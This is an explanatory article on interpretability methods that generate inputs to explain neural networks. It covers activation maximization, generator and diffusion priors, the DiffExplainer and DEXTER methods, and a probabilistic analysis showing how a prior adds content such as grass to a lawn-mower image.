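# Generated explanations of neural networks and the artifacts of the generator

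## Explanations that generate inputs, and where their content comes from

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts until the program does some task well. An image classifier, for instance, takes the pixels of a photograph and gives a probability to each class on a fixed list, such as "volcano" or "candle". The network has layers of simple computing elements between its input and output. A unit is a part of the network, such as a single neuron or a channel (a group of neurons that apply the same filter at different places in the image). Its activation is the number it outputs for a given input, and the activations of a whole layer form a vector, or list of numbers. An engineer can inspect all these numbers and still not know what a unit has learned to respond to, since nobody chose them by hand.

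Researchers have developed many methods for explaining neural networks. A large share are post hoc, a term that *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) uses for methods applied after training that don't change the model. The network that a post hoc method explains is called the target model.

One simple post-hoc method comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat various images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for bars of light in certain positions and orientations. To do the same with a network, researchers run a large collection of natural images (photographs of the kind the target model learned from) through it and keep those that most excite a chosen unit. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, list the weaknesses of this approach.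 The collection may lack the most informative images, and if a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, researchers can't tell from the photograph whether it responded to the bird or the branch. Generating an input to excite the unit is one way around both problems.

### Four kinds of generated explanation

A preferred image is an image built to make a chosen unit respond strongly. It is meant to show what the unit detects.

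An edited image, usually called a counterfactual image, is a real picture changed until the target model gives a different answer. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical medical case, in which a method alters a scan that a classifier labels healthy until the classifier labels it diseased.

Other methods rebuild an input from the activations it caused. Some, such as the one in *Readout Representation* (2025), search for an input whose activations are as close as possible to the recorded ones. Others train a second network to map activations back to pixels. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) is based on the reasoning that the closer the rebuilt image is to the original, the more detail the activations must have kept.

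The newest kind of generated explanation is text. A verbalizer is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and describes them in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained verbalizers for several of Anthropic's Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

### Activation maximization

The standard way to make a preferred image is activation maximization, also called feature visualization, which Erhan, Bengio and others introduced in 2009. It starts from an image of random noise, *x*₀, and runs it through the target model to get the unit's activation, *a*(*x*₀). Backpropagation, the same calculus that training relies on, then gives the gradient: for each pixel, how much a small increase in its value would raise the activation. The method moves every pixel a small step in the direction that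 helps, and repeats:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ + ε · ∂*a*(*x*ₜ)/∂*x*ₜ

Here ε is the step size. Activation maximization performs gradient ascent on the input. Unlike training, it changes the image and keeps the weights fixed. It stops when the activation passes a threshold or after a set number of steps.

The formula doesn't require *x* to look like anything. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) showed how much this matters. They used two classifiers, one trained on handwritten digits and one on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Most of their searches used an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the highest-scoring image found so far for each class, randomly mutates one of these images, and replaces the stored image for any class in which the mutant scores higher. They encoded the images either directly, with a separate number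 for each pixel, or indirectly, with a small network that computed each pixel's colour from its position, which favours symmetry and repetition.

On the digit classifier, both encodings produced images that no person would recognize as digits but that the classifier labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. The direct encoding needed fewer than 50 generations. ImageNet was harder. After 20,000 generations, the direct encoding had reached a median confidence of only 21.59%, although it found unrecognizable images that scored 99% or more for 45 classes. The indirect encoding reached a median of 88.11% in 5,000 generations. Gradient ascent produced a different kind of image, also mostly unrecognizable, with 99.99% confidence.

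The three researchers had hoped for recognizable pictures, and the indirect encoding could draw them. Visitors to a website called Picbreeder had used it to breed recognizable images by selecting the ones they liked, and the ImageNet classifier often labelled these sensibly. The paper's leading hypothesis for why the search fell short is that a classifier learns the probability of a class given an image, but not how probable the image itself is. It divides the whole space of possible images into regions, one for each class. The region for "starfish" can therefore be far larger than the part of it that photographs of starfish occupy, and nothing steers a search that follows only the score towards the photographs.

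Researchers responded by adding a prior, meaning anything that makes some outputs more likely than others independently of the target model. Early priors were handwritten rules, such as a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels or a slight blur at every step. Later work used a generator, a trained model that produces the image. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, searched only among the images that one such network could produce. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that unconstrained optimization still often produces high-frequency artifacts, and its remedy is to rotate, scale and crop the image at random during the search.

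### What the output depends on

Priors made the images readable, but some of what the images show may come from the priors themselves. The content of a generated explanation depends on the target model, the objective (the quantity the method tries to raise or match), the prior or generator, and the search. An artifact is a feature of the output that comes from the generator, prior or search rather than from the target model. The reader sees only the output, which doesn't show where its features came from.

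The 2014 experiments illustrate this. With the classifier and the objective unchanged, one encoding produced images like television static and the other produced regular patterns. Many of the regular images repeated a motif, but the images alone could not show whether the classifier rewarded the repetition or the encoding simply tended to repeat. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by deleting some of the copies by hand. The classifier's confidence dropped slightly for many images, so it did respond to the extra copies.

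The objective affects the image in less obvious ways. Nguyen and colleagues note in their 2019 survey that an image that maximizes the raw activation of the output unit for "hartebeest", an African antelope, is likely to excite the unit for "impala" as well, because the two animals look alike. The probability of "hartebeest" falls when the evidence for other classes rises, so maximizing that instead favours features that set the hartebeest apart, though both images would carry the same caption.

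According to the same survey, searches that start from different random images often converge on similar results, even when the unit responds to several distinct kinds of thing. Somebody who sees one picture, or nine similar ones, may conclude that the unit responds to fewer kinds of thing than it does. The result also depends on how long the search runs. *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, reports that an unconstrained search that runs long enough tends to bring out some of what the neuron detects, although high-frequency patterns still dominate the image.

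People who build these methods have acknowledged the problem for years. Olah and colleagues arrange priors on a spectrum from no constraint to a search through real photographs, and concede that learned priors, which give the most photorealistic pictures, can leave it unclear what came from the model and what from the prior. The 2019 survey acknowledges the same problem with strong image priors in general, but adds that a generator built by the same researchers could also draw quite unrealistic images when the target model required them. For edited images, Kelly and colleagues object that most existing methods explain one black box with another, because a change in the picture may reflect the classifier's decision boundary, the generator's idea of a plausible image, or the optimization. Some editing methods guide the generator with an additional classifier, chosen because its gradients are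 better behaved, and *Back to the Feature* (2025) points out that the edits then depend on that classifier too.

### Two opposite errors

A reader may wrongly credit the target model with something the generator added. Suppose a search for the preferred image of a "lawn mower" unit returns a lawn mower standing on grass. Nguyen and colleagues suggest in their 2016 paper that grass in such an image should make us more confident that the unit has learned to respond to grass. That is reasonable if the grass came from the target model. But their generator was also trained on ImageNet photographs, and if most of the lawn mowers in them were on lawns, the generator might have added the grass itself. This error is easier to catch in text, because a reader can check a statement against the source. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that when a passage refers to a historical dynasty, the verbalizer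 may name a particular king who appears nowhere in the passage. They use the term "confabulation" for a specific, false claim that the describing model supplied.

The opposite error is to mistake something the target model responds to for noise or a failure of the generator. The 2019 survey describes a search for images that would make a captioning network produce the sentence "A bird is sitting on a branch". The search produced branches and trees with no birds, which could easily have been blamed on the generator being bad at birds. But the network also included a bird in its caption for a real photograph of a bird on a branch after the bird had been removed with Photoshop, which showed that the branch was enough to produce that caption.

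Even patterns that look like static may come from the target model. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) studied adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. They altered training images in this way so that a classifier assigned each one to a new class, then relabelled each image with that class. The resulting dataset looked mislabelled to people, but a new network trained on it reached good accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled test images. The invisible patterns must therefore have carried real information about the classes.

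Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the experiment on five sets of medical images, changing no pixel by more than 4 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. On a set of tissue images, the network trained only on such patterns scored 59% on unaltered test images, compared with 11% for guessing and 89% for normal training. On a pneumonia set, it scored 82%, compared with 50% for guessing. The images were small (32 by 32 pixels) and all the networks had the same architecture, so the figures may not apply to clinical systems. They are still evidence that some patterns that look like noise contain information useful for classification.

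Ilyas and colleagues conclude that a prior that removes unreadable patterns from an explanation also hides predictive features that the model uses. This needs some qualification, because not all such patterns reflect real features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial images that exploit real features of the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. A noisy texture in a preferred image could be of either type. The target model responds to both, but only the first type helps explain how it classifies ordinary photographs. The unrecognizable images of 2014 seem to have been a mixture of the two. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images against one ImageNet network and showed them to a second that differed only in its random starting weights. The two networks agreed on the top label, out of 1,000, for about 64% of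 the images, but both gave 99% confidence or more for only about 6%.

Guarding against one of these errors tends to make the other more likely. A strong prior makes the picture readable but gives the generator more room to add content, while a weak prior shows more of the target model's responses but produces pictures that people tend to discard. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes current methods for vision models as liable to produce images that people cannot interpret or images that are not faithful, meaning that they do not reflect what the model computes.

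### Two uses of "perturbation"

The small adversarial changes just described are often called perturbations, and so are the changes made by a large family of explanation methods. Perturbation-based explanation usually means altering parts of a given input and recording how the output changes. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across a photograph and monitored the classifier's output. LIME, a widely used method, divides a photograph into patches and by default replaces some of them with their average colour.

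The 2016 generator method also makes repeated small adjustments, but to the generator's input code, the list of numbers from which the generator produces a picture. The weights of both the generator and the target model stay fixed. The method does not test parts of a given photograph.

Both approaches feed the target model made-up inputs. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) treats this as a fundamental difficulty for perturbation methods, since the altered inputs differ substantially from the training data and models often give invalid outputs for them. These methods usually use the made-up inputs to produce a map of which parts of the original mattered, whereas a preferred image is itself the explanation. This distinction is becoming less clear. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) introduces a version of LIME that fills the hidden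 patches with realistic content from a generative model instead of a flat colour. It reports better explanations than standard LIME, but the measured change in the output depends partly on what the generator painted in.

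## Finding a neuron's preferred image with a generator network

Nguyen and colleagues introduced a method in 2016 that uses a generator network to find the image a chosen unit of the target model responds to most strongly. In their method, the generator turns a code of 4,096 numbers into an image, and the search looks for the code whose image produces the strongest response. Because the generator produces the whole image, the result depends as much on the generator's training as on the search.

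### Training the generator

Nguyen and colleagues took their generator from *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2016). Dosovitskiy and Brox had built it to find out how much information about a photograph remains in the deeper layers of a classifier. The classifier was CaffeNet, an eight-layer network that differs only slightly from AlexNet. Its last three layers, fc6, fc7 and fc8, are fully connected, meaning that each unit receives input from every unit in the layer before. The final layer, fc8, has 1,000 outputs, one for each ImageNet class.

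In training, a photograph *x* goes through CaffeNet as far as fc6, and the activations there become the code *y*. The generator *G* draws a picture *G*(*y*) from the code, and training adjusts its weights to bring the picture closer to the photograph. An exact match is impossible, because fc6 doesn't keep the precise position of every detail. The generator has to fill the gaps, and how it does so depends on the losses, the quantities that training reduces. Dosovitskiy and Brox used a weighted sum of three:

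- The pixel loss, ‖*G*(*y*) − *x*‖², is the squared difference between the two images, pixel by pixel.
- The feature loss, ‖*C*(*G*(*y*)) − *C*(*x*)‖², compares the activations that the two images cause in a fixed network *C*. For the generator that Nguyen and colleagues used, *C* was CaffeNet up to its fifth layer.
- The adversarial loss, −log *D*(*G*(*y*)), depends on a discriminator *D*, a network that learns at the same time to tell generated pictures from photographs. The loss is low when *D* gives the generated picture a high probability of being real.

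Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained versions without some of these losses. With the pixel loss alone, the pictures were blurry because the generator averaged over all the places where a detail might have been. Without the adversarial loss, they were very noisy. Without the pixel loss, the method still worked, but training was less stable and artifacts appeared at the borders. Without the feature loss, the pictures were sharp, but the objects in them were not the ones in the original photograph, because any natural-looking picture that roughly fitted the blurry version could keep the two remaining losses low.

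The full generator does much better, but it still invents detail. Dosovitskiy and Brox measured its error on a scale where 100% is the average distance between two different test photographs. Its pictures were further from the originals in pixels than those of a generator trained on the pixel loss alone (55% compared with 46%), but much closer in fc6 activations (48% compared with 79%). Its pictures are sharp because it fills in the details that the code leaves open with one plausible version, which is the same every time it receives that code.

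### Searching for a code

Nguyen and colleagues write the search as

*ŷ* = arg max over *y* of [Φₕ(*G*(*y*)) − λ‖*y*‖]

Here Φ is the target model, Φₕ is the activation of the chosen unit *h*, and ‖*y*‖ is the length of the code, which grows as its numbers move away from zero. The penalty is small (λ = 0.005). The method also clips each number in the code to between zero and three standard deviations, computed from the codes of real validation photographs. The lower limit is zero because units in fc6 never output negative values. The weights of both networks stay frozen.

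For the "candle" unit, one iteration goes as follows:

1. The generator draws a picture from the current code, which is random at the start.
2. The target model processes the picture and outputs an activation for "candle".
3. Backpropagation through the target model gives the gradient for each pixel. Ordinary activation maximization would now change the pixels directly.
4. Backpropagation continues through the generator and converts the pixel gradient into a gradient for each of the 4,096 numbers in the code.
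5. Each number moves a small step in the direction that raises the activation. The penalty pulls it slightly towards zero, and clipping keeps it within its limits.

In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues write the update, apart from the clipping, as

*y*ₜ₊₁ = *y*ₜ + ε₁ · ∂Φₕ(*G*(*y*ₜ))/∂*y*ₜ − ε₂ · ∂*R*(*y*ₜ)/∂*y*ₜ

where *R* is the penalty and ε₁ and ε₂ are step sizes.

The fourth step accounts for most of the improvement over earlier methods. CaffeNet takes images with about 155,000 pixel values, and changing one number in the code alters many of them in a coordinated way. The step also filters the gradient, so a pattern of pixels that would excite the unit has no effect on the search if no change to the code can produce it. This removes most of the noise that fills unconstrained images, but it would also remove something the unit really responds to if the generator couldn't produce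 it.

### Choices that shape the picture

The limits on the code act as a second prior, alongside the generator, by keeping the search near codes that photographs produce. Nguyen and colleagues report that clipping the code to these limits made the pictures substantially better.

The choice of layer had a more visible effect. Nguyen and colleagues compared generators that used codes from four different layers of CaffeNet. Codes from the two convolutional layers, where each number describes only a small area of the image, produced pictures full of repeated fragments. Codes from fc6 and fc7 produced coherent objects, and those from fc6 looked best. One explanation they offer is that a search over local codes has to adjust each area separately, so nothing determines whether the whole picture should contain one robin or four. Another is that convolutional codes contain many more numbers, which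 makes the search harder.

The target model was the same in all four cases, so a single whole object in the picture doesn't by itself show that the unit needs a whole object. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that CaffeNet had learned the overall structure of objects, but they based this on separate tests in which they trained networks on altered photographs.

They also chose the settings by eye, trying random combinations of penalty weight, number of steps and learning rate and keeping those that gave the best-looking pictures. They reasoned that activation maximization is meant to produce images people can interpret. They mention in passing that they found no correlation between how strongly a picture activated its unit and how recognizable it was. If clear pictures don't activate units more than unclear ones, the preference for clear pictures came from the researchers and not from the target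 model.

CaffeNet supplied the codes, as well as the features for the feature loss. It was also the target model in most of the experiments, so in those cases the generator had been trained with the help of the network it was supposed to explain.

Nguyen and colleagues ruled out the crudest artifact, a generator that copies its training data. They compared each picture in a sample with the closest training photograph of the same class, measured in pixels and in each of CaffeNet's eight layers, and found no sign of memorization.

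### Where the generator's limits show

The generator was trained only to reconstruct ImageNet photographs, but it also worked well when the target model was an AlexNet trained to recognize 205 types of place. It produced less sharp images for a network that classifies human activities in video. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this was because the video network was a heavily modified version of CaffeNet and because its training images showed people doing things, whereas ImageNet photographs mostly show objects.

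To separate the two, they kept ImageNet as the training data and changed the architecture. The pictures were best for CaffeNet, worse for the 22-layer GoogLeNet, and worst for a 50-layer ResNet, the network least similar to CaffeNet. Both deeper networks classify ImageNet more accurately than CaffeNet, so the decline can't be due to their having learned the classes less well. It may come from the mismatch with the generator, or the gradient may deteriorate as it passes through so many layers. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations, and they leave finding a generator that suits all architectures as an open problem.

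Poor training of the target model can also worsen the pictures. The supplementary materials to the 2016 paper describe one network trained on 10% of ImageNet and another trained on 25%. They reached 20.2% and 31.5% accuracy on new photographs, compared with 57.4% for the fully trained network, and their pictures were recognizable but worse.

Nguyen and colleagues compared their generator method with an older one that used handwritten priors. The two usually agreed on what a hidden unit detected, and the generator gave more realistic colours and textures, but it drew the faces of people and animals badly. A unit that detects faces could therefore easily look as if it had learned something vaguer than it had.

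### Plug and Play Generative Networks

The generator didn't cure the tendency of repeated searches to converge. For "cardoon", a plant like a thistle, they usually produced a close-up of one plant on a green background. The photographs that most excited the unit looked like this too, but cardoon photographs in general are much more varied. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, kept the fc6 code and changed the way the search moves through it:

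*y*ₜ₊₁ = *y*ₜ + ε₁(*R*(*y*ₜ) − *y*ₜ) + ε₂ · ∂log *p*(class | *G*(*y*ₜ))/∂*y*ₜ + noise

In this formula, *R* is a network that returns a more typical version of a code, rather than a penalty as before. In the best version, *R* combined the generator, which drew a picture from the code, with the encoder, which computed the picture's fc6 activations. The ε₁ term moves the code towards the codes of photographs in general, the ε₂ term moves it towards the chosen class, and the noise keeps the search from settling on one picture.

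A prior can compete with the target model. Nguyen and colleagues varied the prior's weight, ε₁, while searching for "planetarium". At zero, the search stayed with one picture, and at small values it moved from one planetarium to another. At the largest value, the prior overrode the classifier, and the search moved among generic images unrelated to planetariums. They chose 0.00001, with ε₂ at 1, because it gave the best quality and diversity for many classes, so the prior's influence was again set by how the pictures looked.

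The added variety was useful. For a hidden unit that earlier researchers had identified as a face detector, the new method produced human faces, dog faces, masks, and houses whose windows resembled eye sockets. The pictures were still less varied than photographs. A separate classifier recognized the intended class in 59.6% of them, compared with 76.1% of real ImageNet images.

The generator's training data still limited the results. When the researchers replaced the classifier with a captioning network and searched for images to match a sentence, the results were poor for "people" and "giraffe", which are not ImageNet categories. Some searches also produced unrecognizable images that the captioning network scored highly, so a learned prior doesn't fully prevent fooling images like those from 2014.

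### Searching for a prompt

More recent methods use a text-to-image diffusion model as the generator. Such a model starts with random noise and removes it in steps, guided by a text prompt. *DiffExplainer* (Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues, 2024) searches for the prompt that makes the diffusion model draw pictures that excite the unit. A language model represents each word as a vector, and *DiffExplainer* adjusts such vectors by gradient ascent, so the result need not correspond to any real word.

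Each step of the search uses new starting noise, because with fixed noise the method found prompts that worked only for that noise. The objective is therefore the unit's average activation over all starting noise, and the result is a prompt that can produce any number of different pictures.

Pennisi and colleagues argue that the 2016 generator hides a classifier's biases. For CaffeNet's "bee" class, the 2016 generator produced bees, while their method, DiffExplainer, produced flowers with no bee. DiffExplainer also produced dogs, snow and trees for "dog sled", and the US flag for "flagpole". In their view, the 2016 generator can only produce images like its training data, so it returns a typical bee whatever the classifier relies on.

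If pictures of flowers raise the score for "bee", the classifier responds to flowers, whichever generator drew them. But it may respond to bees as well, in which case neither picture is an artifact and each shows part of what the classifier responds to. The claim about the older generator is also too strong, since when the target model was trained on places, the generator drew ballrooms and jail cells, which were not in its own training data. A diffusion model has its own training data and associations too, presumably including one between bees and flowers.

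Pennisi and colleagues also compared their results with Salient ImageNet, a dataset in which people have labelled five important features of each class as core (belonging to the object) or spurious (such as background). For classes of animate things whose features were all core or all spurious, DiffExplainer agreed with more than 80% of the labels. For classes with a mixture, agreement fell to about 50%, which is chance level. They attribute this to the quality of the labels. They also acknowledge that the search is unstable and produces unclear images from some starting points.

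*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) restricts the search to real words. It gives BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, a template such as "a picture of a … with … and …". The search changes only a single vector placed in front of the template. BERT fills the blanks, the diffusion model Stable Diffusion draws the resulting prompt, and the classifier scores the picture. An approximation called Gumbel-softmax lets the gradient pass back through the choice of words.

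In practice the gradient was too weak by the time it reached the adjustable vector, so Carnemolla and colleagues added a second loss. They record the word that has worked best so far in each blank, and the second loss trains the vector to make BERT predict that word.

The test of the final prompts covered 30 ImageNet classes, 15 with only core features and 15 with only spurious ones. Stable Diffusion drew 100 pictures from each prompt, and the score was the percentage of these pictures that the ResNet classifier assigned to the intended class.

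| Prompt | Classes with spurious features | Classes with core features |
|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 43.06 | 86.40 |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41.20 | 78.53 |
| DiffExplainer | 33.20 | 47.66 |
| DEXTER | 63.00 | 87.86 |

DEXTER's average is 75.43, compared with 64.73 for the class name. Almost all of the gain comes from the classes with spurious features, where a picture of the object alone often isn't enough for the classifier. The score also depends heavily on the search. Removing the second loss lowered the average to 11.83, even though the classifier, BERT and Stable Diffusion were unchanged.

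The words can show what a classifier relies on. On Waterbirds, a dataset in which most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land, DEXTER found "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for water birds and "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for land birds, without needing any photographs. None of these words names a bird. Carnemolla and colleagues used them to sort the training photographs by background, then trained a new classifier to do well on every group. Its accuracy on the worst group was 90.5%, up from 62.6% with ordinary training, though another method reached 92.4%. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces in which few of the blond people are men, the same procedure raised worst-group accuracy at recognizing blond hair from 47.7% to 91.3%, the best of the methods compared.

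DEXTER can also write a report on a classifier's biases. A vision-language model captions 50 generated pictures, and a second instance of the model summarizes the captions. To test this, the researchers trained two classifiers to tell people in their twenties from people in their fifties. They trained one on mostly men for the younger group and mostly women for the older, and the other on balanced data. Human raters, who knew which classifier was biased, gave the reports an average of 4.01 out of 5.

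The reports are less convincing than the rating. In the report on the younger group, the excess of men appears only as a slight tendency, after supposed biases in skin tone and facial features that the researchers had not introduced. The first problem listed in the report on people in their fifties is that the faces look too young. These observations could come from the classifier, Stable Diffusion, the captions or the summary, and readers can't tell from the text which it was.

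Carnemolla and colleagues ran two checks for such contamination. In one, they started the search with a misleading word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger". The average score was 76.8, about the same as without the misleading word, so the search recovers from a bad start. But both conditions used the same BERT and Stable Diffusion models, so a bias built into either model would have affected both conditions equally.

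In the other check, they added visual cues from each report to the plain prompt with the class name. The average score rose from 64.73 to 81.06. Scores rose for 20 classes, stayed at 100 for seven and fell for three. The largest fall was 17 points, for "rifle", after they added people in dark clothing. This is good evidence that most cues help to produce pictures the classifier accepts, but weaker evidence that the classifier relies on the cues themselves. The largest gain, 81 points, was for "miniskirt", where the added cue, "women wearing miniskirts", may simply have helped Stable Diffusion to draw a miniskirt.

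DEXTER's pictures also scored highest on CLIP-IQA, a measure of image quality that uses an image-and-text model to compare each picture with the phrases "Good photo" and "Bad photo". Their score was 0.94 out of 1, compared with 0.89 for DiffExplainer and 0.74 for the 2016 method. But this score doesn't involve the target model, so a better generator would raise it even if the explanations became less faithful. Zhou and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that earlier visual methods are systematically biased. Their alternative, EnergyDPS, applies the target model's gradient during the denoising steps instead of searching for a prompt.

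## How the prior adds content to the image

Zhou and colleagues base their criticism of earlier methods on probability theory. They treat a generated image as a draw from a distribution over all possible images. They can then calculate, at least in simple cases, how much of the image comes from the prior.

### A penalty is a prior

Let *s*(*x*) be the activation of the chosen unit for an image *x*. A regularized search looks for

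*x̂* = arg max over *x* of [*s*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*)]

where *R* is a penalty, for example on differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ is its weight. Now consider a distribution that gives each image a probability proportional to the exponential of the same quantity:

π(*x*) = exp(*s*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*)) / *Z*

The constant *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

log π(*x*) = *s*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*) − log *Z*

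Since log *Z* is the same for every image, the image that maximizes *s*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*) is also the most probable image under π. And since the exponential of a sum is a product,

π(*x*) ∝ exp(−λ*R*(*x*)) · exp(*s*(*x*))

The first factor doesn't involve the target model, so it is a prior. The second raises the probability of images that excite the unit. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the resulting image mixes what the unit detects with the biases built into the penalty. For instance, a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels tends to produce over-smooth pictures whatever the unit detects.

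Nguyen and colleagues had proposed a similar interpretation in their paper on Plug and Play Generative Networks. They wrote the joint probability of an image and a class as *p*(*x*) · *p*(class | *x*), where the classifier supplies the second factor. By Bayes' rule, this product is proportional to the probability of the image given the class. Here *s*(*x*) is the logarithm of the class probability. If *s*(*x*) is a raw activation instead, the algebra still holds, but the result can no longer be interpreted as the probability of an image given a class.

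The 2019 survey classifies older methods by the prior they imply. A search without a penalty has a uniform prior, under which static is as probable as any photograph. A penalty on the squared size of the pixel values, *R*(*x*) = ‖*x*‖², is equivalent to a Gaussian prior (a bell curve) with variance 1/(2λ) for each pixel. The 2016 method has an approximately Gaussian prior on the code and assigns zero probability to any image its generator can't produce.

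A prior can also enter through the starting image, without appearing in the objective. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) uses this approach to visualize features inside a diffusion model. The method runs the diffusion model while pushing its activations in the direction of the chosen feature, then searches from the resulting image. According to the paper, introducing the prior this way is sufficient because such searches tend to settle at the nearest interpretable maximum. For the same reason, some of the starting image's content may remain in the final image.

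### Sampling instead of maximizing

A distribution's most probable image can be very different from the images it usually produces. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a Gaussian in *d* dimensions, with variance 1 in each. Its most probable point is the centre, but nearly all samples lie about √*d* away from it. The probability that a sample falls within half that distance of the centre is at most exp(−9*d*/64). For 4,096 dimensions, the length of the code in the 2016 method, this bound is exp(−576).

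They therefore prefer to draw samples from

*q*(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*) · exp(β*s*(*x*))

Here *p* is the distribution of natural images and β is the strength of the target model's influence. At β = 0, *q* is the prior. Increasing β raises the average activation. Zhou and colleagues prove that, of all distributions with at least a given average activation, *q* is the closest to *p*. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*)) over images *x* drawn from *q* and is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

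The prior's contribution becomes clear from comparing two images:

*q*(*x*₁) / *q*(*x*₂) = [*p*(*x*₁) / *p*(*x*₂)] · exp(β[*s*(*x*₁) − *s*(*x*₂)])

If both images excite the unit equally, the exponential is 1 and only the ratio of their prior probabilities remains. Suppose a unit responds only to lawn mowers, so a mower on grass and the same mower on concrete activate it equally. If the prior makes the grass version nine times as probable, the sampler will produce it nine times as often, whatever the value of β.

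### A feature the unit ignores

A small example shows the size of the effect. Each image *x* consists of two numbers, the strengths of features A and B. The unit responds only to A, so *s*(*x*) = *w*ᵀ*x* with weights *w* = (1, 0). The prior is a Gaussian with mean zero, variance 1 for each feature, and a correlation of 0.8 between them, so its covariance matrix Σ has the rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1).

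Apart from a constant, the logarithm of *q* is

−½*x*ᵀΣ⁻¹*x* + β*w*ᵀ*x*

Completing the square turns this into

−½(*x* − βΣ*w*)ᵀΣ⁻¹(*x* − βΣ*w*)

again apart from a constant. So *q* is a Gaussian with the same covariance as the prior and its mean at βΣ*w*. With β = 2, the mean is (2, 1.6). B appears at 80% of the strength of A, although the unit ignores it. With an uncorrelated prior the mean would be (2, 0).

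Maximizing instead of sampling makes no difference here, because the most probable point of a Gaussian is its mean. Increasing β to strengthen the target model's influence also makes no difference, because A and B increase in the same proportion.

Other weights can produce even more misleading results. The table gives the mean of *q*, again with β = 2.

| Unit's weights for A and B | Correlation of 0.8 | No correlation |
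|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 1.6) | (2, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (3.6, 3.6) | (2, 2) |
| (1, −0.5) | (1.2, 0.6) | (2, −1) |
| (1, −0.8) | (0.72, 0) | (2, −1.6) |

With weights (1, −0.5), B appears in the image even though it lowers the unit's activation. When the weights are (1, −0.8), B lowers the activation more, but the image contains no sign of B or its effect.

In this model, the strength of each feature in the image is proportional to the feature's covariance with the activation over the prior's images, rather than to the weight the unit gives it. The same distinction matters when brain researchers predict behaviour from the strength of connections between brain regions. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* gives an example in which one connection equals the behaviour minus some noise and another equals the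 noise alone. The best prediction adds the two with equal weights, even though the second connection is unrelated to the behaviour. The study reports covariances because its aim is to identify connections that vary with the behaviour. Researchers need the weights to find out what a unit responds to, but the generated image gives them something closer to the covariances.

A generator can create the correlation by itself, even if the prior treats the numbers in the code as independent. Suppose the code has two independent numbers, *y*₁ and *y*₂, each with variance 1, and the generator computes A = *y*₁ and B = 0.8*y*₁ + 0.6*y*₂. A and B then have a correlation of 0.8. The search raises *y*₁ to 2 and leaves *y*₂ at zero, because *y*₂ has no effect on A. The generator turns this code into A = 2 and B = 1.6. Setting *y*₂ to about −2.7 would bring B to zero, but it would increase the penalty without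 raising the activation.

### Grass in the lawn-mower picture

If A is the mower and B is the grass, the two-feature example can test the argument of Nguyen and colleagues that grass in a generated picture of a lawn mower is evidence that the unit responds to grass. The argument holds only if grass is less likely to appear when the unit ignores it. With an uncorrelated prior, the picture for a unit that ignores grass contains no grass, while the picture for a unit that responds equally to both contains equal amounts of mower and grass. With a correlation of 0.8, the amount of grass relative to mower is 0.8 for the first unit and 1 for the second. A viewer would see a mower on grass in both cases, so the generated picture is about as ambiguous as the photographs the generator learned from.

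Real generators are far more complicated than a two-number Gaussian, so how much they add has to be measured. Their associations can be strong. *DifFRACT* (2026) describes a text-to-image diffusion model that was prompted for a white stop sign, a black ladybug and a blue pomegranate, and drew all three objects red. No target model was involved, so the red came from the generator. Suppressing a single internal feature for red corrected only a minority of the pictures, because features linked to the objects restored the colour. Suppressing three of those features as well produced the requested colour in most pictures. With such a generator, the preferred image for a unit that recognized stop signs purely by their shape would probably still show a red one.

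Other evidence suggests that the 2016 generator doesn't always fill in the usual surroundings. When the target was a caption about a bird on a branch, it drew branches without birds. Nguyen and colleagues also generated images for one network at intervals of 10,000 training steps. The early images for "swimming trunks" showed people against a blue ocean, and by about 300,000 steps they showed the clothing itself. The generator was the same throughout, so the change must have come from the target model. This comparison is better evidence than a single picture, but it doesn't prove that the early network relied on the ocean. The prior may have determined more of the early images because the unit had not yet learned to recognize trunks.

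The tests with altered photographs in the 2016 paper don't settle the question, because they covered overall structure, colour and sharpness but not the things that usually surround an object. Removing the grass from the lawn mower image and measuring the activation again would be a direct check. In the two-feature example, (2, 1.6) and (2, 0) both give an activation of 2, which shows that B has no effect.

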